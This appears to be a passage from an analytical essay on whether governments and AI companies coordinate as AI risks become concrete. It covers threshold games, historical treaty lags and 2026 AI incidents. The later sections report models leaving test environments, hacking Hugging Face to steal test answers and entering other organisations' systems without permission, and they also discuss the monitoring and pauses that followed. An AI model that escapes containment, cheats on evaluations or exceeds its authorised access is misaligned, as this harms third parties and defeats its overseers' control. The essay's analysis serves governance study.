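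A 2014 experiment varied the width of the range in which the threshold could fall and found a dividing line, with groups often succeeding when the uncertainty was small and nearly always failing when it was large. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* describes the same pattern across several experiments and reports that an uncertain threshold makes catastrophe "all but guaranteed". People still contribute more when the threshold is uncertain than when there is no threshold.

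The payoffs of a single player show why. Take Milinski's game with a 90% risk, treat it as one decision, and suppose that the other five players have each given €20, so the fund holds €100. If the sixth player, Clara, knows that the threshold is €120, giving €20 saves the group and leaves her with €20. Giving nothing leaves her with €40 and a 90% chance of losing it, which is worth €4. She should give, and so should everyone else in her position. Cooperation is stable here because each player's contribution decides the outcome. (If nobody else gives, Clara can't reach €120 alone and should give nothing, so the players still need to trust one another.)

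Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from €60 to €180, so the average is still €120. If Clara gives nothing, the €100 already in the fund has a one in three chance of being enough, and she can expect to end up with €16 on average. If she gives €20, the chance rises to one in two, but she has only €20 left to protect and can expect €11. She should keep her money, although her €20 would have helped everybody else.

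She would still hold back even if failure meant losing everything for certain, because she could expect about €13 by giving nothing and €10 by giving €20. The other players have the same reason to hold back. If everyone gives the same amount, the most they can each give without any selfish player wanting to change her contribution is about €12. That gives the group only a 12% chance of success, though they would all do best if each gave about €24.

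The dividing line appears in this example too. If the players know the threshold to within €8 either way, each is willing to pay enough to make the group completely safe, but if they know it only to within €9, each would rather pay a little less and take a chance. Raising the chance of loss from 90% to 100% moves this line by less than €1. In this example, therefore, knowing the threshold more precisely helps cooperation far more than making the loss more likely.

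This is a serious problem for Fridman's hope that people will come together as the threat becomes "more concrete and real". An incident such as the Hugging Face hack can persuade people that AI systems might escape control. In the game's terms, it raises their estimate of the loss, or of the chance that a threshold exists. But they can't learn from it how much more capable a system would have to be before nobody could stop it. A company can accept that the danger is real and still argue that its next model is safe to release, and its competitors can say the same about theirs.

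The experiments suggest that governments would gain more from tests that narrow down where the danger begins than from further proof that it would be terrible. An agreed limit might also help, even if its position is somewhat arbitrary, because everybody could see who had crossed it. But it would work only if the players punished whoever crossed it, since staying below it would not clearly save them.

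### How far the games resemble an AI race

The players in the early experiments were mostly students who could lose at most a few euros, and people might try harder to save their lives. Governments can also sign treaties, send inspectors and impose penalties, while Milinski's players could only choose how much to pay.

Other differences make cooperation easier in the games than it would be over AI. All of Milinski's players started with the same amount, so "a fair share" had an obvious meaning. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* found that when players started with unequal amounts, the poorer ones contributed a disproportionate share. The United States, China and a country with no AI industry would have much more to argue about. More importantly, nobody in these games could win anything by making the disaster more likely, whereas a company that takes fewer precautions may capture a huge market.

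For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 338 people online and paired them as rival companies developing a technology. In every round, each player chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved the company forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved it one and a half steps and earned more points immediately. The company ahead at the end won 100 points, or 50 if the two tied. But a winner who had always chosen unsafe development had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the version of the game. A winner who had chosen it only some of the time faced a proportionally lower risk.

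A single unsafe choice can be profitable even in the most dangerous version of the race. Over nine rounds, the average length, two players who always choose safety tie and get 59 points each. If one of them makes a single unsafe choice, he wins with 110 points and runs a 10% risk of losing them, so he can expect about 99. But if both respond to each other by choosing unsafe development in every round, each can expect only about 7 points. Two people who both prefer safety could therefore end up in an unsafe race that earns them little money.

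Players often chose unsafe development in every version. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found practically no difference. People's general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either. These results count against the idea that greater danger automatically brings greater caution, although both risks were high and players may have treated them as much the same.

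The rival's choice in the previous round did predict unsafe choices. For a player who was level with the rival and had just chosen safety, the odds of switching to unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had been unsafe, which would raise a 50% chance to about 65%. Players also tended to be less safe when they were behind, as the paper's title suggests, but the evidence for this was statistically weaker and depended on how the researchers analysed the data. They looked for both patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment needs to confirm them.

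If the pattern holds, players who copy a rival's recklessness may also copy its restraint, which could help people. In this experiment, players were more likely to switch to safety after a rival had been safe. One leading company that visibly slowed down might therefore change its competitors' behaviour more than a frightening report about the risks they all face.

*AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* (2026) also involves AI, but uses a more traditional version of the game, in which language models urge players to be cooperative or selfish while their group tries to prevent a flood. The experiment concerns AI's influence on coordination against a danger unrelated to AI.

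The race experiment has the opposite limitation. Its players competed for a prize, but a reckless player risked only his own winnings, and a rival who had stayed safe lost nothing when the reckless player failed. An experiment closer to the danger Christiano describes would let a single reckless winner wipe out everyone's money, and would not tell players how many shortcuts would cause that loss.

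## How the world responded to earlier dangers

Governments have faced dangers with far more at stake than the few euros players could lose in the laboratory games, and historians can date the warnings and the responses fairly exactly. The table below covers five such dangers, with SARS and Covid-19 in separate rows. It gives the response lag from both the first serious warning by experts and the event that made the danger visible to everyone, because people may disagree about which was the clear warning.

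| Danger | First warning | Visible event | Agreement | Effect | Lag from warning | Lag from event | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone loss | 1974, hypothesis that CFCs destroy ozone | May 1985, report of the Antarctic hole | September 1987, Montreal Protocol | Harmful gases peaked around 2000; Antarctic recovery expected around 2066 | 13 years | 2 years 4 months | Adequate, after later tightening |
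| Nuclear war | 1945, scientists predict an arms race | October 1962, Cuban Missile Crisis | June and August 1963, hotline and partial test ban | Less fallout; arsenals grew until 1986 | 18 years | 8 to 9 months | Prompt but shallow |
| Reactor accidents | 1979, Three Mile Island | April 1986, Chernobyl | September 1986, notification convention | Duty to warn other countries from October 1986 | 7 years | 5 months | Prompt but shallow |
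| SARS | 1994–95, plague in India and Ebola in Zaire | March 2003, global alert | May 2005, revised health regulations | In force from 2007; worked poorly in 2019 | 10 years | 2 years 2 months | Prompt but shallow |
| Covid-19 | 2003, SARS | January 2020, global emergency | May 2025, Pandemic Agreement | Not yet in force | 22 years | 5 years 4 months | Late |
| Climate change | 1979, US National Academy of Sciences report | No single event | 1992 convention; 2015 Paris Agreement | Lower projected warming; emissions at a record in 2025 | 13 years; 36 to Paris | – | Late |

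Governments responded quickly after the visible event in most of these cases, but in every case the response came at least seven years after the first warning.

### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs, the gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but factories kept making the gases for other uses. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in May 1985, and 28 months later governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which every country has since ratified.

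This is the best historical example for Pichai's argument, but the discovery of the hole influenced the agreement less than people often assume. Governments had signed a framework convention on ozone in Vienna two months before the hole was reported. When they met in Montreal, scientists had not yet established that CFCs caused it, and the aircraft measurements that largely settled the question came out a few weeks after the signing. The negotiators acted mostly on the theory from 1974.

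The original protocol was also too weak. It required countries to halve their production of the main CFCs by the end of the century, but chlorine in the stratosphere would have kept rising. Governments agreed on a complete phase-out in 1990 and brought it forward in 1992. In 1988, the response would have looked prompt but weak, so an adequate agreement on AI could still follow a weak first one. But the weak ozone agreement was useful only because there was time to improve it.

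*Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the UN's weather agency (WMO), reports that ozone-destroying gases over Antarctica have fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the hole. According to the 2022 international assessment, the ozone there should return to its 1980 level around 2066, 92 years after Molina and Rowland's warning.

Weather can hide the ozone hole's long-term trend in any one year. The 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992 (WMO, 2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere, attributes the size of the 2026 hole to an unusually strong polar vortex. It quotes a NASA scientist's estimate that the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting gases were still at their peak levels. Someone who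 judged the treaty by the latest hole would have gone from thinking it a success to being disappointed in it within a year. People who judge AI policy by the number of incidents in a year could easily make the same mistake.

### Nuclear weapons and Chernobyl

Few threats have become as concrete as nuclear weapons did at Hiroshima. Ten months later, in June 1946, the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority control every dangerous stage of atomic energy, inspect all countries and punish violators, with no country able to veto the punishment. Once this system was working, the United States would give up its bombs. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and would not give up its veto. Each side feared being cheated if it moved first, and the plan had effectively failed by the end of the year. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb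 in 1949.

The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 produced faster results. By the following June the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on a hotline, and in August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. But diplomats had been negotiating a test ban since the 1950s. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections, and both superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. The world's nuclear arsenals grew from roughly 30,000 warheads in 1962 to about 70,000 in 1986.

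The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, and the hotline made a war through misunderstanding less likely, but neither dealt with the weapons themselves. Frightened governments agreed on what they could settle quickly, which was a small part of the problem.

Governments moved even faster after Chernobyl. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union did not announce the accident until two days later, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. By 26 September the members of the International Atomic Energy Agency had adopted a convention that obliges countries to report accidents that could send radiation across a border. The drafters could build on voluntary reporting guidelines that the agency had written after the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania.

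Countries could accept the convention easily because it only required them to report accidents. It did not make any reactors safer, but Soviet engineers separately modified the other reactors of the same design to make them safer. Some of those engineers had known since 1983 that inserting the control rods could briefly increase the reactor's power, the flaw that contributed to the explosion. Governments did not adopt a convention on reactor safety until 1994, and it relies on countries reviewing one another's reports.

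### Pandemics and the climate

The World Health Organization had been revising its rules on outbreaks since 1995, but the work went slowly until SARS spread from China to more than two dozen countries in 2003. China had known about the disease for months before reporting it. The regulations that governments adopted in 2005 require a country to notify the organization within 24 hours of concluding that an outbreak could become an international emergency. Even so, the organization learned about the cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 from a local health authority's website.

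Covid-19 was a much larger warning but led to a slower agreement. The WHO describes the Pandemic Agreement of 20 May 2025 as legally binding, but countries cannot ratify it until they finish an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines and drugs developed from them. In November 2026 they were aiming to finish the annex in time for the May 2027 World Health Assembly, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). President Trump withdrew the United States from the talks in January 2025.

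Delegates to the WHO's PABS negotiations disagree about whether they are late. In *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, Ramakrishnan (2026) reports for an advocacy group that the September round ended without consensus. Delegates were still negotiating the definition of a "pathogen with pandemic potential", among other subjects, and some delegations saw no reason to rush when so much was at stake. The same month, one of the pandemic agreement's architects warned against losing momentum, according to Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026).

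Scientists and companies were much quicker. Regulators authorised the first well-tested Covid-19 vaccines in December 2020, eleven months after researchers published the virus's genome. Vaccines can work without a treaty, and the companies that develop them can sell them. This difference in speed fits Rohin Shah's worry that governance will fall behind technical work.

Climate change has had no single disaster comparable to Chernobyl. In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C, a range that stood for most of the next four decades. Governments signed a framework convention in 1992, set targets for rich countries in 1997, and agreed in Paris in 2015 to let every country choose its own target. Annual emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60% above their 1990 level.

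The response to climate change has had some success, with projections of warming by 2100 falling from nearly 4°C to below 3°C. But the danger has become more concrete every decade for almost half a century, and governments have responded more strongly each time without catching up with it. Pichai's "self-modulating" mechanism seems to exist here, but it is slow, and AI may leave much less time to respond.

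### When disasters change policy

Political scientists call an event that suddenly draws attention to a problem a "focusing event". John Kingdon introduced the term in 1984 as part of a theory in which governments change course when people notice a problem, somebody has already worked out a policy, and the political mood is favourable. The opportunity usually lasts only about as long as the public and the media pay attention to the event.

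Kingdon's theory fits the table well. Before the Cuban missile crisis, Chernobyl, SARS and the discovery of the ozone hole, negotiators already had a framework, a draft or a set of guidelines to work from, which explains much of the speed of the response. After Covid-19, the hardest question was how countries should share pathogen samples in return for vaccines, and nobody had an answer that both rich and poor countries would accept. A serious AI accident will therefore probably lead to whatever measures people have already prepared, whether or not those measures would prevent an AI takeover.

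Thomas Birkland defined the idea precisely enough to test. His definition, which DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues quote in full in *During Disaster* (2021), covers events that are sudden and fairly rare, do harm or reveal a possible harm, affect a particular place or group, and become known to officials and the public at virtually the same time. The last requirement matters because it leaves people with an interest in the status quo little time to prepare their defence. Birkland's cases in *After Disaster* are earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents.

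Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that most such events change which issues dominate the debate. The groups involved then fight over the events, with some trying to widen the issue and others trying to contain it. The Exxon Valdez oil spill off Alaska in 1989 broke a long deadlock in Congress, which passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year. School shootings in the United States attract at least as much attention but seldom lead to new policy, because each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem. The arguments over whether the Hugging Face hack was about rogue AI or careless companies resemble the debates after school shootings more than the response to the oil spill.

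DeLeo and colleagues argue that Covid-19 was not a classic focusing event, because it developed over months and experts had expected something like it. It dominated the news and the business of Congress, but by early 2021 the authors saw little sign that governments had learned lessons they could apply to similar dangers. They also warn against treating a new law as proof of learning, since many laws passed after disasters only send more money to existing institutions. Among AI dangers, a model's break-in to a hospital network would be closer to a classic focusing event than the gradual handover of the economy that Shah described, because it would be sudden and visible.

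Famous cases can mislead because people remember the disasters that led to reform. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) avoided this problem by looking at 85 countries. It compared the floods, storms and other natural disasters that each country suffered in 2007–2011 with the change in its disaster policies by 2011–2015. If disasters drive reform, the countries that were hit unusually hard should have improved the most.

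About three quarters of the countries in the study reported progress, but those that had more frequent or more severe disasters than usual reported no more progress than the others, and slightly less on most measures. Individual countries varied a great deal. Chile and Japan both had disasters that were unusually deadly by their own standards, but Chile reported one of the largest improvements in the study and Japan reported almost none.

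One weakness of the study is that governments graded their own policies on a five-point scale, and a disaster may have made some of them grade more honestly. Floods are also familiar, so a government learns less from another flood than it would from the first serious AI accident. Still, the result counts against the expectation that the response will grow with the harm. It is also mildly encouraging, because most countries improved their policies whether or not a disaster had hit them.

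### Does advanced AI have what made ozone solvable?

A small number of chemical companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, and the American firm DuPont alone made about a quarter. The 1963 test ban needed only three countries to agree for it to matter. Greenhouse gases, by contrast, come from nearly every farm, factory and car. AI currently looks more like CFCs, since a handful of companies in the United States and China train the most capable models and depend on even fewer makers of advanced chips. Having so few parties makes coordination easier, but this advantage may not last, because anybody can copy a model once its developer has published it.

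DuPont came out in favour of international limits on CFCs in 1986, when it expected to have substitutes within about five years and a ban was likely to create a market for them. Similarly, the superpowers could stop poisoning the air with nuclear tests and still develop new weapons, because they could test underground. Climate policy became easier in the 2010s, when the price of solar power fell by almost 90%.

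Nobody has a safe substitute for superintelligence that would be worth as much to its owner. The nearest candidate is a collection of narrower systems, which Carlsmith considered but thought unlikely to remove the incentive to build dangerous ones. A partial substitute might be enough for a partial agreement, in which companies keep selling their current models but delay much stronger ones, just as the superpowers moved their nuclear tests underground. But the agreement would forbid the most profitable models, and the pressure to build them would grow.

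The test ban also shows how much verification matters. Instruments in other countries could detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, but small underground explosions were hard to tell from earthquakes, so the ban left out underground tests. Similar monitoring has helped the ozone treaty. In 2018 scientists noticed from air samples that somebody was producing a banned CFC again. They traced much of it to eastern China, and the emissions soon fell.

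AI meets this condition only in part. Large data centres are hard to hide because they need enormous buildings and a lot of electricity. But an inspector cannot easily tell from outside whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Better algorithms are also harder to detect than CFCs, which can be measured in the air.

Finally, ozone loss threatened people in the countries that had to act. Using official American estimates, Scott Barrett, who ran the threshold experiments with Astrid Dannenberg, put the Montreal Protocol's benefits to the United States at about $3.6 trillion, mostly from preventing skin cancer deaths, and its costs at $21 billion. The benefits would have been about $1.4 trillion even if no other country had joined, so the United States had good reason to phase out CFCs whatever others did. This made ozone a much easier problem than the threshold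 games, in which a player's contribution is wasted unless others contribute too.

An AI takeover would harm presidents and chief executives as surely as anyone else, so AI seems to meet the condition. But they also have the most to gain if all goes well, and many of them doubt that the harm is coming. Unlike the United States with CFCs, a country that stopped developing AI alone would bear the full burden of stopping and remain exposed to everyone else's AI. Covid-19 is another reason not to rely on this condition, because the pandemic treaty is still unfinished even though the disease put a British prime minister in intensive care and an American president in hospital.

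There are only a handful of cases, and people chose the conditions after they knew how each case had ended, so a good fit between conditions and outcomes is weak evidence. Comparisons within a single case are better evidence. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop the nuclear tests that they could replace and monitor, but continued the ones they couldn't monitor, although their weapons and their fear of war were the same for both kinds of test. This comparison suggests that the lack of a substitute and the difficulty of inspection are more serious obstacles for AI than any shortage of fear.

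### A record that only survivors can compile

The table cannot include a danger that killed everyone, because nobody would have survived to record it. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) work out how far this could mislead people who estimate risks from the past. If 1,000 planets like Earth each had a 50% chance of a gigantic volcanic eruption in a given period, about 500 would have one. If intelligent life had only a 10% chance of surviving an eruption, it would survive on about 50 of those planets, as well as on the 500 without an eruption. Observers would then exist on about 550 planets, of which only 50, or 9%, had an eruption in their past. Survivors who took 9% as the risk would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

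The error grows as survival becomes less likely. If an eruption always killed everyone, observers would never find one in their history, however common eruptions were. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in estimates based on history when an event would certainly end humanity. They had mainly natural hazards in mind, but the reasoning also applies to the claim that humanity has always managed to save itself before.

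Philosophers dispute how large a correction this calls for. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues against the claim that the historical record is biased in this way. The answer depends largely on whether people may count their own survival as evidence. Suppose the survivors with a clean record initially thought the chance of an eruption was equally likely to be 50% or 5%. Survival is more likely on a safe planet, so if it counts as evidence, their confidence in the higher figure should fall from 50% to 34%. If they must take their survival for granted, it should fall only to 48%.

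Among the dangers in the table, the effect matters most for nuclear war. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the missile crisis would end in war at between one in three and even. If he was right, the hotline and the test ban are what happened after a lucky escape, and someone who cites them as evidence that people respond well to warnings should also count the worlds in which the warning was the war. (A nuclear war in 1962 would probably have left some historians alive, so the shadow here is only partial.)

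A more ordinary kind of selection also affects every row. Each visible event left most people alive and their governments in charge, so governments had time to respond. The lags can help estimate how governments behave after a warning of that kind, but not whether one will come from AI before people lose control.

The choice of cases may also make humanity look worse at handling danger than it is, because people are less likely to remember a danger that was dealt with before it caused a disaster. In July 1974, before anybody had been hurt, a group of leading biologists asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments that combined the genes of different organisms. Researchers largely complied, and in February 1975 they met at Asilomar in California to agree on safety rules under which most of the work could resume. However, few laboratories could do such experiments at the time,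 and no company was yet earning money from them.

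## What companies, lawmakers and the public did after the AI incidents of 2026

In the second half of 2026, AI companies valued at around a trillion dollars or more had to decide whether to pause after their own models broke into other organisations' computers. Unlike the biologists who paused their experiments in 1974, these companies had investors to answer to. The aftermath was the first large test of whether the world will coordinate as AI risks become concrete, and by early December it had lasted only four and a half months.

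### The warning and its interpretation

On 21 July OpenAI announced what it called an "unprecedented cyber incident". During an internal test of hacking ability, two of its models had left their test environment, reached the open internet and broken into Hugging Face. They were trying to steal the answers to the test, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a “Warning Shot” to the World* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that OpenAI published a fuller account on 26 August, calling the incident a "warning shot" for the company and the world.

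Other companies soon disclosed incidents too. By the end of September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta had reported a model that reached beyond its test environment (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *A timeline of developments in AI safety* also names Google (Ortutay, 2026). The Berkeley law lecturer James Dempsey cites a count of tens of thousands of incidents of similar misbehaviour across the industry (Dempsey, in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*). With a total that large, most of the cases must be minor.

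In 2019, Rohin Shah predicted small failures of this kind. The July models were too weak to cause a catastrophe, and the public learned about them within weeks. The incidents therefore served as a warning, the first step toward an adequate response, with two reservations.

One reservation is that OpenAI itself was slow to see the warning. According to Axios, people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that the company had not noticed a hack that lasted for days. The New York Times later reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The other reservation is that the models were cheating on a test. That is good evidence that companies can lose control of what their models do, but much weaker evidence that a model would try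 to take power and keep it.

It is harder to judge how widely people recognized the incident's significance. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote a week after the announcement that AI developers had long expected such an incident and that this was an open secret among them (Toner 2026). *What Makes a Warning Shot?* agrees that little about the hack was new and asks why this moment made an impression when earlier ones had not. Platformer's columnist thought at the time that few people were ready to acknowledge the implications.

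The people who did react disagreed about the cause. Kate Klonick had already argued that hype about rogue AI would lead regulators to the wrong fixes. Cris Thomas, a security specialist at the software company Semgrep, made a similar point to Muncaster. He said the AI did not design the experiment, lower the guardrails or decide to keep going after the warning signs appeared. "Humans did that," he said. Ortutay noted in an October update of her timeline that critics were still blaming the companies' security lapses three months after the announcement.

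Thomas is right about who was responsible, and his reading leads to a useful fix, better security. But it is less reassuring than it sounds. If experienced engineers at a leading company made mistakes that let a model out, other engineers will make mistakes with more capable models, and those models will be better at finding the mistakes. The two readings differ more over what else needs fixing. Keeping the models in their test environments will satisfy someone who sees only a security lapse, but someone who also sees badly aligned models will want to know why they tried to leave.

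### OpenAI's two pauses

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused the research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It checked each kind of work before letting it resume. On 18 August, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. Its largest planned run was still on hold.

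The hack was only part of the reason. On 7 August OpenAI had concluded that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, the highest in its safety framework. Altman also told the journalist Alex Heath that OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

Some of the new precautions were expensive, which suggests that they were not only for appearances. OpenAI began monitoring its models' internal activity and actions during training and testing, and told staff to pause any work that triggered a serious alarm unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. It estimated that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run those models.

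The new precautions did not prevent another escape. A research model gained limited access to the internet, so OpenAI paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. The second pause was slightly shorter than the first but covered more of the company's work. OpenAI did not react less the second time, although doubters had expected people to get used to such incidents.

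During the second pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those that airlines and nuclear power stations use. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and admitted that such arguments are hard to make rigorous for AI, because each new level of ability can bring unexpected behaviour.

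By 18 November OpenAI had turned some of this into rules. *Managing frontier AI risk* requires frontier models to be trained without a live internet connection, and requires a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. These promises are much more specific than those OpenAI had made in the summer. But OpenAI wrote the rules, decides whether it has met them and can change them.

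The company meanwhile kept selling more capable AI. On 29 September, during the second pause, it presented a range of products that act more independently, including a new personal assistant. It said it would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", but was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. It delayed one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, then released a more advanced one, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, about fourteen weeks after it had first judged that Astra might be critically dangerous.

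Whether the release counts against the response argument depends on what the pauses were for. If OpenAI needed a few weeks to build adequate safeguards and then built them, the system worked as Pichai would hope. If nobody knows how to make such a model safe, the pauses only delayed the danger. OpenAI's description supports something in between. The company says its ability to understand, align and secure its models "must stay ahead" of their capabilities, but it does not claim that it will.

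As suggested in an earlier section, a company withdrawing a profitable model for a year would be strong evidence for the hopeful view, while legislative hearings would provide almost none. Two-week pauses fall somewhere in between. Suppose a hopeful forecaster had put the chance of such pauses after this kind of incident at 80%, and a doubtful one had put it at 40%. After seeing the pauses, someone undecided between the two views should raise their confidence in the hopeful one from 50% to 67%.

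### Did Anthropic follow?

The expectation that the world will coordinate as AI risks become concrete depends on rivals acting together, and in August they did not. Days before OpenAI announced its first pause, Anthropic had argued that its safeguards were good enough for it to continue. It cited a 186-page report on its models' risks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Axios observed that neither company was stopping and that all the frontier developers had settled on the milder word "pacing". The developers had also signed a joint letter called "Pacing the Frontier".

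On 9 October, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, and it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that the company had postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and most general stage of training. The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, and give Anthropic time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

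Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei said no incident had prompted this delay. That makes it better evidence for the response argument than a pause during an emergency, because an adequate response to superintelligence would have to come before the disaster. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race whose American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), thought readers should also count the researchers Anthropic was moving from capabilities to safety work.

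Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to help build better ones. The wait is directly relevant to Paul Christiano's worry about AI that does AI research. But if a company trains one such model every three months, the wait lengthens the cycle by only about 15%. Amodei presented it as an experiment and a small first step.

Amodei (2026) explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* why he expects restraint to spread. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". The process resembles the imitation that Fernández Domingos and Han saw in their laboratory race.

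The events of 2026 are consistent with this account but don't prove it. OpenAI slowed down in August and Anthropic in November, but in between Anthropic had its own incidents and went public, and the political mood changed. Any of these might have been enough to make Anthropic slow down. Two companies slowing down also helps less if others use the time to catch up, which is one reason Amodei wants the law to govern the pace. He still considers a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely.

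### An agreed limit

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted frontier developers to agree on limits to how far AI could exceed human intelligence. The limits could rise over time, but a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. They argued that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. They would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control of its future, and they thought every frontier developer should be willing to promise the same.

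Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, found Altman's concern hard to take seriously because he runs one of the largest AI companies and could slow it down himself. That is a fair criticism of OpenAI's own pace. But a company that stops alone may be overtaken by a less careful one, and the usual remedy is an agreement.

The proposal also fits Barrett and Dannenberg's threshold experiments. Nobody knows how capable an AI has to be before people lose control of it, but an agreed limit would at least give developers a definite threshold.

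For this to work, they need a way to measure how capable a model is. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but he thought perplexity would make a poor limit because it misses much of what makes models capable and companies could easily game it. Such a limit would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which makes models better at tasks without making them much better at predicting text.

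A rival that publishes its own figures within four days is taking the idea seriously. But Kaplan's last objection is difficult to answer. Christiano particularly fears reinforcement learning, so a badly chosen limit could steer development towards the models he considers most dangerous, much as the 1963 test ban moved nuclear tests underground.

The two companies cooperated most closely on a narrower problem. On 5 December they jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, withheld their methods, and brought forward their own move to newer standards that the weaknesses do not affect. Although they compete fiercely, they dealt with the danger together before it had harmed anyone.

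But cryptography had advantages that superintelligence lacks. Security researchers have long had a custom of warning those at risk before publishing a flaw. A substitute already existed, as it did for CFCs, because governments had approved new standards to prepare for quantum computers. And neither company had to give up a product.

### Laws from before July and promises from after it

Politicians were busy too. Dempsey describes a "whirlwind" of lawsuits, investigations, bills, pledges and task forces, and warns that a lot of it may be "churn". Sorting the main American and European measures by date and legal force supports him:

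| Measure | Date | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force since 2024, with duties starting in stages | Binding |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Binding: published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | Binding from January 2027: incident reports within 72 hours, fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
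| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed July 2026 | Binding from January 2027, with yearly independent audits from 2028 |
| Letter from 15 state attorneys general to OpenAI | 3 August 2026 | A request to preserve records |
| Subpoenas from Alabama and California | 20 August and 30 September 2026 | Binding, but only on the production of evidence |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | 29 September 2026 | Voluntary |
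| Democrats' bills on testing and liability | Planned for January 2027 | None yet |

The Hugging Face hack did not influence the four laws at the top. The governor of Illinois signed that state's law in the same month as OpenAI's announcement, which was too soon for the hack to have shaped the text. The measures that followed the hack are investigations under existing law, promises and plans.

OpenAI already had duties under older laws when the incident happened. In May, it had published a framework explaining how it would comply with California's law and the EU's code of practice (OpenAI (2026)). It reported the hack to the European AI Office, which supervises the most capable models. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the law required this report but might not require one for future incidents. Like the convention that followed Chernobyl, a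 duty to report does not alone make anything safer, but it does stop a company from keeping a warning secret, provided that the duty covers the right events.

The fines are small for companies of this size. New York's maximum for a first violation comes to about 70 cents for every million dollars of OpenAI's reported valuation. Bad publicity, lawsuits and the loss of business customers are probably stronger reasons to comply.

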